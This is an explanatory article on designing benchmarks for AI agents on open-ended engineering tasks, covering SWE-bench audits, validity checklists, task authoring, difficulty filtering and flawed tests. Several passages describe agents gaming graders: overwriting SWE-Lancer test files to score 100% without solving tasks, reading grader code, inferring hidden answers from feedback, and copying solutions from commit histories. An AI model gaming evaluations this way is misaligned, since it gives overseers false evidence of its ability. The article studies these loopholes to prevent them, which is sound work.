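# How to design benchmarks for AI agents on open-ended engineering tasks: realism, scoring and contamination

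## What an agent benchmark is and what its score is meant to show

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well AI agents do some kind of work, such as repairing software or designing an aircraft. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or open web pages, then looks at the result and decides on the next step, sometimes for hours. Benchmarks are older than agents, and *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, uses an established definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods.

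An agent benchmark needs more than a dataset and a metric. A battery-charging problem from *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering tasks from Einsia.AI's Navers Lab, illustrates the parts. The *task* is to charge a lithium-ion cell as fast as possible without breaking limits on voltage, temperature, lithium plating and long-term wear. The *environment* is everything the agent can see and act on, including the problem statement and a naive constant-current charging profile to improve on. The *harness* (or scaffold) is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and limits. The *budget* limits the agent's effort, here by capping the number of attempts. The *grader*, here a cell simulator that the agent cannot modify, turns the agent's work into a *score*.

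*Frontier-Eng* also gives a compact formal version. For each candidate design x, the grader returns v(x), which is 1 if the design respects every hard limit and 0 if it doesn't, and s(x), a number for how good the design is, which counts only when v(x) = 1. The agent starts from a valid design x₀ and may submit B more, seeing the grader's verdict each time. Its result is the best valid score it found:

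s* = max s(xₜ), over all t from 0 to B with v(xₜ) = 1.

Invalid designs use up budget too, so careless guessing has a price.

An agent benchmark score describes a model in a particular harness under a particular budget, and changing either can change the score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of 300 programming tasks with an early harness based on retrieving files and 28.3% with a better one. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran one model on 16 physics design tasks under two budgets. The model's mean normalised score was 0.098 with two hours and 40 trial evaluations, and 0.150 with four hours and 60 evaluations. The number of valid final designs rose from three to six. Only four tasks improved and two got worse, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gain.

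In a question-and-answer test, the model gets a question and gives one reply, which a script compares with a key. An agent takes many steps, each of which can change the environment, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Its results, such as code, a design or an altered database, are also harder to check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

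### Open-ended, long and hard

An open-ended task has many acceptable solutions and usually no point at which the work is finished. The battery task is open-ended because many charging profiles are valid, and a valid one may still be too slow. *Frontier-Eng* phrases the question for such problems as "how good a solution can the agent find within budget?"

Open-endedness is separate from length and difficulty. Building the Linux kernel from source, a task in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, takes a while, but the build either produces a working kernel or doesn't. BrowseComp's questions are about facts that are very hard to find on the web but easy to check once found, so they are difficult without being open-ended. Tuning twelve control settings for a simulated quadrotor, a task in *Frontier-Eng*, is a small job but has no natural end.

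In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide when to stop. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks built around that decision by a team at Mercor, a company that sells expert labour to AI developers. Agents get between 4 and 18 hours per task and no pass mark, and in 91% of runs the agent handed in its work before time ran out. Models differed in when they stopped, with GPT-6 Astra using 95% of its time on average and Claude Fable 5.1 using 65%. The tasks stay open-ended even with much shorter limits. When the team ran some models at 1/128 of the normal time, which is under four minutes for an eight-hour task, the agents still had to find the best solution they could.

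### One run of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, one of the most popular benchmarks for AI programming, falls partway along this scale. Many different code changes can solve one of its tasks, but a task counts as done when the code passes a set of tests. How SWE-bench is built is worth examining in detail because more open-ended benchmarks can go wrong in the same ways.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tasks in *SWE-bench* from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, often with new tests that check them. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each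 change and kept only the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

One of them comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that Sphinx formats a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but never the tests. It has to write a patch, a file listing the lines to change.

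The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, so they catch repairs that break something else. A typical task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups. The original developer's fix, which SWE-bench calls the gold patch, passes by construction, so it serves as a reference solution showing that at least one answer can pass the grader.

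On the Sphinx task, a model called SWE-Llama found the right function and then rewrote it as though the setting were always on. The patch looked plausible, but it failed a test that checks the output with the setting off. Running the tests is meant to expose errors like this one.

The first results, from 2023, hardly involved agents. The models received a selection of files, wrote a single patch and could not run the code. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search algorithm chose the files. By August 2024, the leading agents, which could work in steps, had reached 20%.

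That month OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset. It had hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of them saw a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became the new benchmark. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that broken tasks had lowered the model's original score. Companies came to report Verified scores routinely when they announced models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting them, because many of the remaining tests rejected correct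 work and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Validity

The complaints about SWE-bench concern validity, meaning whether a score shows what people take it to show. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits validity into two questions and builds the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around them.

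A task has *task validity* if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A task that can be solved by a shortcut fails this condition, and so does one that nobody could solve. Grading has *outcome validity* if an agent passes if and only if it really did the task. A score is good evidence of ability only when both conditions hold.

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. The benchmark simulates customer service, and some requests in its airline section are deliberately impossible, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees the rule and refuses. The grader mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, which after a correct refusal is unchanged. An agent that immediately returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged. It passes 38% of the airline tasks,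 compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues file this case under both headings, I think rightly. An agent can leave the database unchanged without knowing any airline rules, so if that counts as success, the task doesn't require that knowledge. If success instead means giving the customer a proper answer, the grader is passing agents that never gave one. A simple precaution is to run a do-nothing agent first and publish its score.

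The team went through ten widely used benchmarks with the checklist. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results. These were popular benchmarks chosen to cover different kinds of work, not a random sample, and a count of flawed benchmarks doesn't tell you how far off the scores are. For several of them the team measured that separately:

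| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random test inputs never varied in shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
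| OSWorld (using a computer), browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The last row shows that scores can also be too low, though people tend to worry only about inflated ones. In a smaller example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution would have.

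The checklist also helped with repairs. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications, and one of the attacks it looks for uses a SLEEP command to make a database pause. Its grader gave credit whenever the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. This error inflated results by 32.5%.

### What rests on the scores

AI developers use benchmark scores partly as advertising. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

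They also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sorts models into risk levels, and in 2024 SWE-bench was one of several tests behind the "Medium" level for autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a more recent release, has separate chapters on the evaluations behind its judgements about self-improvement and cyberattack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly uses pre-release tests to inform the company's judgement that the model could help with known biological and chemical weapons but not novel ones, and that it is far from replacing Anthropic's own researchers. Governments are interested too, and Reuel and colleagues point to the UK's Inspect testing framework and Article 51 of the EU AI Act.

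No company says that a single benchmark settles such questions, but errors in either direction still matter. An inflated score can lead people to buy a product that doesn't work as promised. A score that is too low, like GPT-4o's 16%, can make a model look safer than it is, which is the reason OpenAI gave for repairing SWE-bench.

### Three demands that conflict

People who build these benchmarks want realistic tasks, reliable scores and solutions that the agent has never seen, but it is hard to have all three. SWE-bench used real bugs to make its tasks realistic, and the developers' own tests to make grading repeatable and fairly easy. However, every solution was already public.

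Writing new tasks avoids that problem at first, but good ones are scarce. About 400 candidate tasks for OWE-Bench passed the automatic checks, and only 26 made it into the benchmark. With so few tasks, the scores are imprecise. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%, with a 95% interval of 46.2% to 63.0%. Cole and colleagues have released the benchmark and the records of the agents' runs, so outsiders can check the work, but future models may be trained on this material.

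Making a task more realistic can also make it harder to score reliably. The easiest task to grade spells out every requirement and has one correct result, whereas an engineer often has to work out what the requirements are. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, add that each step towards realism gives agents more to look at and change, and so more ways to score without the intended ability. An agent can memorise the answers to a fixed list of questions. If it has a whole computer to work on, it may also find the grader's files there. If it can submit repeatedly for feedback, as engineers do with their own tests, it may be able to work out the hidden answers from the replies.

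## Where tasks come from and how they are worded

Benchmark designers get tasks in three main ways. They can mine public work, as SWE-bench does with bugs that developers have already fixed. They can borrow tasks from competitions, university courses and older benchmarks. Or they can have experts write new ones, known as authored tasks, whose solutions nobody has published.

### Mined tasks

Mining tasks from pull requests takes little work, because each pull request already includes a solution and tests. The problems are also real ones that somebody wanted fixed. SWE-bench got more than 2,000 tasks this way, while the expert-written benchmarks described below have between 8 and 100.

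One drawback of taking tasks from pull requests is that the solutions are public, so a model may have learned them in training. Another is that nobody wrote the pull requests as assignments. OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that developers use issues and pull requests to work with one another, often through long exchanges, so the description, the final code and the tests don't always fit together. Suppose a user reports a crash, a maintainer replies that the function should return an empty list, and a developer writes a test for the empty list. An agent that sees only the user's report can't know about the list. If it makes the function return a clear error message instead, its patch fails even though the change is reasonable, because the developer wrote the test to confirm one particular change.

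Problems like this were common in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also mines repositories and that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some faults were in the tests. Others were in the instructions, which either left out requirements that the tests enforced or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

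### Tasks from competitions and courses

*Frontier-Eng* mixes borrowed and new tasks. Its 47 tasks come from five kinds of source:

- engineering competitions, such as the ISCSO contests, in which entrants design the lightest truss or tower that stays within its structural limits
- academic benchmark suites, including emulators of chemical reactions and a collection of quantum circuits
- classic coursework, such as MallocLab, in which students write a program that allocates computer memory
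- industrial simulation tools, such as the physics simulator MuJoCo and a model of a data centre
- original tasks from specialists in fields such as optics, inventory management and battery chemistry

Borrowed problems come with rules that somebody else has already worked out. The ISCSO organisers have archived their data, constraints and scoring rules, and MallocLab comes with a mature set of tests. *Frontier-Eng* could therefore cover many fields without inventing each problem. It accepts a task if the task has a self-contained description, something the agent can edit, a working evaluator and a valid starting design. An automated review checks the code, and human maintainers then check the engineering.

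None of those four conditions requires the problem to be new. Solutions to a well-known course assignment are probably online, and the assignment may also be too easy. Bercovich (2026) helps review the third version of Terminal-Bench. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, he quotes its rule that a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days. The rule mentions simple compilers and operating systems.

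MallocLab might well fail that test, but it suits *Frontier-Eng* better than it would suit a pass-or-fail benchmark. The score depends on how fast the allocator is and how little memory it wastes, so an agent that already knows a working solution has a head start but can still improve on it.

### Tasks written by experts

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 programming tasks written by engineers who know the codebases. The team works at Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that expert-written tasks are better than mined ones. However, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its audit.

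Each task is a change request, or ticket, worded as a senior engineer might assign it. It says what the change should achieve but not how to make it. Engineers can propose a change they have made or wanted in a public project, or take up an old issue that nobody has resolved. They can also add unpublished code to a project and build a task on it, or use a codebase of their own. They may not reuse a bug that somebody has already fixed in public. Of the 100 tasks, 98 were new changes to public projects with no unpublished code added.

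The author begins with a short draft that contains the exact version of the code, the ticket and a plan for grading. A reviewer either approves the draft or sends it back, even if it is almost good enough. Reviewers reject drafts that are unreadable, that prescribe an implementation, that rely only on an AI judge, or that pose a problem the author hasn't solved. This check comes first because it takes the least effort and lets reviewers reject a bad idea before the author builds an environment for it.

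After approval, the author builds the environment, the reference solution and the grader. AI may help set up the environment, but the idea and the solution must be the author's own. The reference solution has to score 100% and the unchanged code 0%. The author then runs Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. If it scores zero every time, somebody has to investigate, because a broken grader would produce the same result as a very hard task. A senior engineer checks the finished work. The final set includes work by 17 of the 39 engineers who wrote tasks.

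Authored tasks take a lot of labour. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took months of correspondence and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. Authored tasks can also be badly specified, because the author knows the answer and may not notice what the instructions leave out.

### Good and bad reasons for a task to be hard

Vrdoljak and colleagues require that difficulty come from reasoning and never from withheld information. They list four valid sources:

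- *Cross-module synthesis.* The agent has to combine knowledge from several parts of the code.
- *Real trade-offs.* Making the program faster, for example, costs something that the ticket says to preserve.
- *Discoverable conventions.* The project follows a rule that nobody wrote down but that the existing code makes clear.
- *Chained work.* An early decision affects what the agent can do later.

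They also list four invalid ones. Two make a task unfairly hard, because a necessary fact appears nowhere in the repository or because the grader accepts only one implementation and the ticket doesn't indicate which. The other two make it too easy, because a single file reveals the whole answer or because the agent can read the grader or the reference solution.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a discoverable convention and a missing fact, because the ticket states neither. A convention is discoverable if a careful engineer could find it in the material provided. OpenAI therefore gave the AI agents in its audit access to the full repository, so that they could check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. The tickets in ExpertCrowd-SWE can have a median length of 148 words, even though the median reference solution changes 471 lines, because the repository contains the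 remaining details.

Bercovich suggests a test for the instructions. If two experts each wrote a grader from them, any solution that passed one grader should pass the other. When an author and a reviewer disagree about whether a fact is obvious in their field, they can add it to the instructions and run the agents again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, the difficulty came from the missing fact. He has seen many authors create this kind of difficulty on purpose by taking a task that agents can solve and deleting words from the instructions until the agents fail.

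He also objects to what he calls clerical difficulty, where an agent does the work but gets no credit because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number. Formatting matters in real software, but it isn't what Terminal-Bench sets out to measure. Another warning sign is a reference solution that fixes a fault without first running any commands to find it, because the author may be using knowledge that the agent can't get.

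One of Bercovich's own tasks, installing Windows XP on a virtual machine, is hard in the way he recommends. The instructions state the requirements openly in a few short paragraphs, but the agent has to work out the whole approach. It must prepare an installation disc that answers every setup question in advance. If it misses one, the installer opens a window and waits indefinitely for a click. The task never made it into the official benchmark because each installation took 30 to 60 minutes, which made it too cumbersome to run.

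### TasteVal's six criteria

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wanted to measure how well models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments. In their set-up, the model under test proposes experiments and a separate, fixed agent writes the code. They built eight tasks themselves, at an average of about 30 hours each, and required every one to meet six criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
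|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solution is online, and copying one from a similar problem doesn't score well |
| Saturation-resistant | The best possible score is far above what experts achieve |
| Realistic | The task resembles work in frontier AI research |
| Continuous | The result is a number on a scale, not a pass or fail |
| Non-trivial expert scores | An expert can far exceed a naive solution within 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI |
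| Diverse | The tasks together cover many research topics |

The second and fifth criteria place the human result in the middle of the scale, leaving room below for weak models and above for models that outperform the experts. The fifth also limits the realism that the third requires. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that frontier research uses far more computing power than a single chip and rarely offers such quick, clean feedback.

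Every task goes through three reviews. The team checks the written description against the criteria before building anything, then examines agents' trial runs for technical faults and wrong scores. Finally, a person tries to cheat the task, then solves it properly.

To keep the real tasks private, the team published the wording of one it didn't use. The agent has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts held-out text as well as possible. The goal takes a couple of sentences, but the full instructions run to several pages. They specify that the agent may delete words, tidy spaces and change capital letters, but may not translate or paraphrase. An agent that spends days trying to raise its score will probably find any gap in the rules, so an open-ended task has to define what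 is allowed much more carefully than a bug report does.

### How OWE-Bench went from 400 tasks to 26

OWE-Bench, Mercor's set of long engineering tasks, had the most elaborate selection process of the benchmarks here. Its experts had a master's degree or PhD in their field, at least ten years of experience, or both. Before building a task, each expert had to submit a proposal that identified the relevant public work, the engineering that would remain after adapting it, the deliverable and a way to check it. Where they could, task authors also ran the closest existing tools on the finished task. None of those tools scored above 0.259 out of a maximum of 1.

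Cole and colleagues then put the tasks through several checks:

1. Automatic tests confirmed that a missing or invalid submission gets the minimum score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline.
2. In exploit trials, the team told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering. In some of these trials the agents could read the grader's source code.
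3. In difficulty trials, a frontier agent attempted the task three times. The team rejected the task in its current form if the agent's average score reached two-thirds of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling.
4. Three human reviewers each had to approve the task.

The exploit trials seem particularly worth copying, since they look for loopholes before anyone has published a score that depends on them.

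### What happens when only hard tasks remain

The difficulty trials lower scores by design. If designers discard the tasks that current agents do well on, those agents will do badly on the rest, however capable they are at engineering in general. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 54.6% on OWE-Bench therefore doesn't mean that it gets about halfway on a typical engineering job, and Cole and colleagues say that their results describe this selected set.

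Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A, B and C each solve half of 100 candidate tasks, and which tasks one model solves is unrelated to which the others solve. If the designers discard every task A solves, A scores 0% on the remaining 50, while B and C still score about 50%. If they also discard every task B solves, about 25 tasks remain, on which A and B score 0% and C still scores about 50%. Real models overlap much more in the tasks they solve, and OWE-Bench's threshold is less severe, but the bias still favors models that weren't used for filtering.

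*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured such effects on four language-understanding datasets, using 18 models as filters. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Some of that change was noise, because a few answers can change a model's rank when scores are close together. Models built on the same base as the filter also did much worse on the filtered sets.

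*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studied filters in which a panel of models votes on which questions to drop. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, filtering penalized the models on the panel, even when they were scored on answers in a prompt format that the vote had not used. When half the panel came from one model family, other models in that family were also penalized slightly.

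Filtering questions doesn't always change how models rank. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used six models to select questions and then tested a seventh, repeating the process until each of the seven models had been the one tested. Filtering lowered scores by 8% to 16% but didn't change the ranking. That is reassuring for large sets of short questions, but less so for 26 long tasks, where a few selections can have a large effect.

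To limit the bias, Cole and colleagues followed a suggestion by Phang's team and used a varied set of filter models: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Fable 5.2, which was not a filter model, came first, 10.4 points ahead of Astra in second place. Some of that lead could come from the filter. But the filter can't explain the whole ranking, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon weren't filter models either and still scored below three of the four that were. Running all the models on a sample of the rejected tasks would show how much the filtering affects the results.

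A difficulty filter can also mistake broken tasks for hard ones. Phang and colleagues found that their filter kept a disproportionate number of examples whose answers human annotators disagreed about. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) therefore recommends diagnosing every task that all models fail before counting it as difficult, and repairing or removing it if necessary. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing tasks that an audit had flagged raised the average score on all five benchmarks examined, by about 13 points on one of them. Faulty tasks may have been holding scores down, but scores would also have risen if the audit had mistaken hard tasks for faulty ones. The OWE-Bench team read every agent's run to look for unfair failures.

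### When better instructions triple the score

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a building engineering benchmark that allows a direct test of wording. It draws on eight projects that engineers had already completed, such as forecasting how many people will occupy a building or calibrating a model of its heat flow. Each engineer described the job as though assigning it to a colleague. An AI reviewer then questioned the engineer until seven things were clear: the objective, the input data, the software, the settings needed to reproduce the work, the deliverables, the scoring and the rules for retrying. This took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the engineer's time.

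Six models at three levels of reasoning effort completed 414 runs using different versions of the requests. On the seven tasks that had both an original and a structured request, the average score rose from 27 out of 100 with the original to 75 with the structured one. The share of successful runs rose from 5% to 76%.

Most agents that failed on the original requests had done reasonable engineering. An AI grader attributed 101 of the 120 failures to unclear requirements. Some agents delivered one combined file when the scoring script required seven daily ones, and others started a forecast at the wrong hour. In a weather-data task, all nine Claude runs retrieved the right data but failed because their files lacked coordinate columns that the request had never mentioned.

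The score of 27 therefore mostly reflects whether the agents guessed what a hidden script would accept, and measures little of their engineering. It also doesn't show how well they would handle a vague request at work, where they could ask questions. The agents in Buildrix had nobody to ask, and other benchmarks also leave out the ability to ask for clarification. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, partly because they would have needed a human in the loop.

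The score of 75 is a better measure of engineering, but it applies to a job that someone has already specified in unusual detail. The clarified requirements cover the scoring as well as the work, so part of the gain may come from knowing what earns points. Jaffe and Sherburn did the reverse on four TasteVal tasks, hiding the scoring rule and the validation data. They rate a model by how much less compute it needs than the best human expert to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.0's rating fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The model made up for some of the missing information by building its own test data.

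Wording can also change comparisons between models. In Buildrix, the structured request raised Claude Haiku 5.5's average by 62 points and that of the larger Claude Opus 5.5 by 33, so the smaller model gained 29 points relative to the larger one. A team choosing which model to buy would need to test them on requests like the ones its own staff write.

More instructions don't always help. When Jiang and colleagues added the engineers' advice on how to do the work, the average score fell slightly, from 77 to 74, and the success rate fell from 79% to 68%. On a heat-pump modelling task, most agents that received the engineer's workflow followed it and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven runs, the agent looked more closely at the errors, found an operating mode the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. The pilot is small, but it supports the advice of both Bercovich and the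 ExpertCrowd-SWE team to describe the result and leave the method to the agent.

Changing a single number in the instructions can also affect the score. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and none of the four-hour runs had run out of time. The model had read the deadline early on and paced its work to fit.

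## Tests that reject correct work or accept incomplete work

A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of error. It can fail work that does what the task asked (a *false rejection*, or false negative), or it can pass work that doesn't (a *false pass*, or false positive).

The two errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model really solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share α of its correct solutions and accepts a share β of its incorrect ones. The measured score is then

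p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct solutions (α) and accept 15% of incorrect ones (β). A model that really solves 60% of the tasks then scores 60%, although one in ten of its credited solutions is wrong. A model that solves 20% scores 30%, and one that solves 95% scores about 86%, so the gap between them shrinks from 75 points to 56. False rejections also lower scores more as models improve, because there is more correct work to reject.

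### Four kinds of flaw

After its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the prompt (the task description) never specified.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
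- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low coverage produces false passes, while the other three mainly produce false rejections.

A SWE-bench Verified task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has an overly strict test. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws class diagrams. The task is to make these diagrams show the types given in type hints, the notes in Python code that state what type a value should have. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. If an agent solves the problem with a differently named function, Python raises an error when it loads the test file, and the patch fails before any test checks a diagram.

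One task from the mathematics library SymPy has an underspecified prompt. The prompt describes only one issue, which is that the function `nthroot_mod`, used to solve equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

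A prompt can be misleading in a detail as small as a space. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task from the OpenLibrary project whose prompt specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of low test coverage from the web framework Django. The task was to make Django pass the password to PostgreSQL's command-line client through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the developer's patch converts the password to text. The test tried only a password that was already text. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

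A stricter test may not be fair here. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so a test for them arguably enforces an unstated requirement. The test is fair if a careful engineer would have handled the case without being told. Designers can't remove both errors just by adding tests, because a new test that catches incomplete work may also reject work that meets every stated requirement.

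### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description left out, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had other problems.

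The 59.4% covers only the 138 audited tasks, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If the reviewers were right about those 82, then 16.4% is a minimum for the full benchmark, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% shouldn't be applied to those tasks, since a task that a strong model keeps failing is more likely to be broken than one it solves every time. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, say that estimating how common the flaws are in the full benchmark would require a representative sample.

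At least 82 tasks are flawed, and if no agent could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so the models may have been running out of solvable tasks. But the limit isn't strict, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen solutions in training.

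Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated a much lower share of flawed tasks, 5% to 10%. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of 6% for the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gave 10%.

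Ten percent would be 50 tasks, far fewer than OpenAI's 82. One likely reason is that Brand and Denain counted every task that three or more of the submissions solved as free of flaws. An agent can sometimes pass a flawed task by guessing or remembering the right function name. OpenAI's sample included tasks that o3 solved in some runs and failed in others, so its reviewers could catch such cases. They also found flaws in 59% of the tasks they examined, compared with 35% for Brand and Denain, even though Brand and Denain judged strictly to get an upper bound.

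Jarmak cites a different audit that compared issues with pull requests and found mismatches in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 68 tasks. OpenAI had found tests for undescribed behaviour in about 26 tasks. Not every mismatch makes a task unfair, but the higher count is another reason to treat 16.4% as a minimum, and the estimate of 5% to 10% now looks too low.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

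OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, while engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken.

Those numbers imply that the best model passed many of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the AI-assisted count and 482 by the engineers' count. At least 56 of the passes, or 105 if the engineers were right, must therefore have come from broken tasks. Low-coverage tests, lucky guesses and copying could each account for some of these passes. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the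 projects' commit histories.

Other teams have audited the same 731 tasks and found even more problems. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used an AI model to score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100, and only 461 tasks reached the threshold of 80, so 37% fell short. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark with 642 tasks, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731, or 66%. The percentages differ partly because the audits looked for different things. The V2 team also repaired tasks that were too easy because the instructions gave away details of the solution, and a task that needs a repair isn't necessarily useless. Still, all of these audits found faults in many of the tasks.

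### Why audits of failures miss false passes

A false rejection leaves a plausible patch and a failed test to investigate, but a false pass looks like any other success, so nobody has much reason to examine it. OpenAI's February sample contained tasks that o3 often failed, and the July filter used failure records to look for flaws. Both audits were therefore better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak.

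The two July reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The human engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

The same imbalance appears in smaller projects. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 caused false rejections and only two caused false passes. In all but one case, the team had at first blamed the model. By contrast, the audit behind the code-generation benchmark *CodeAssay* (2026) examined 138 tasks whether or not models had failed them. It found weak tests in 59 and tests of unstated behaviour in 28. The benchmarks differ, so this comparison only suggests that including passed tasks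 in an audit can reveal a different mix of flaws.

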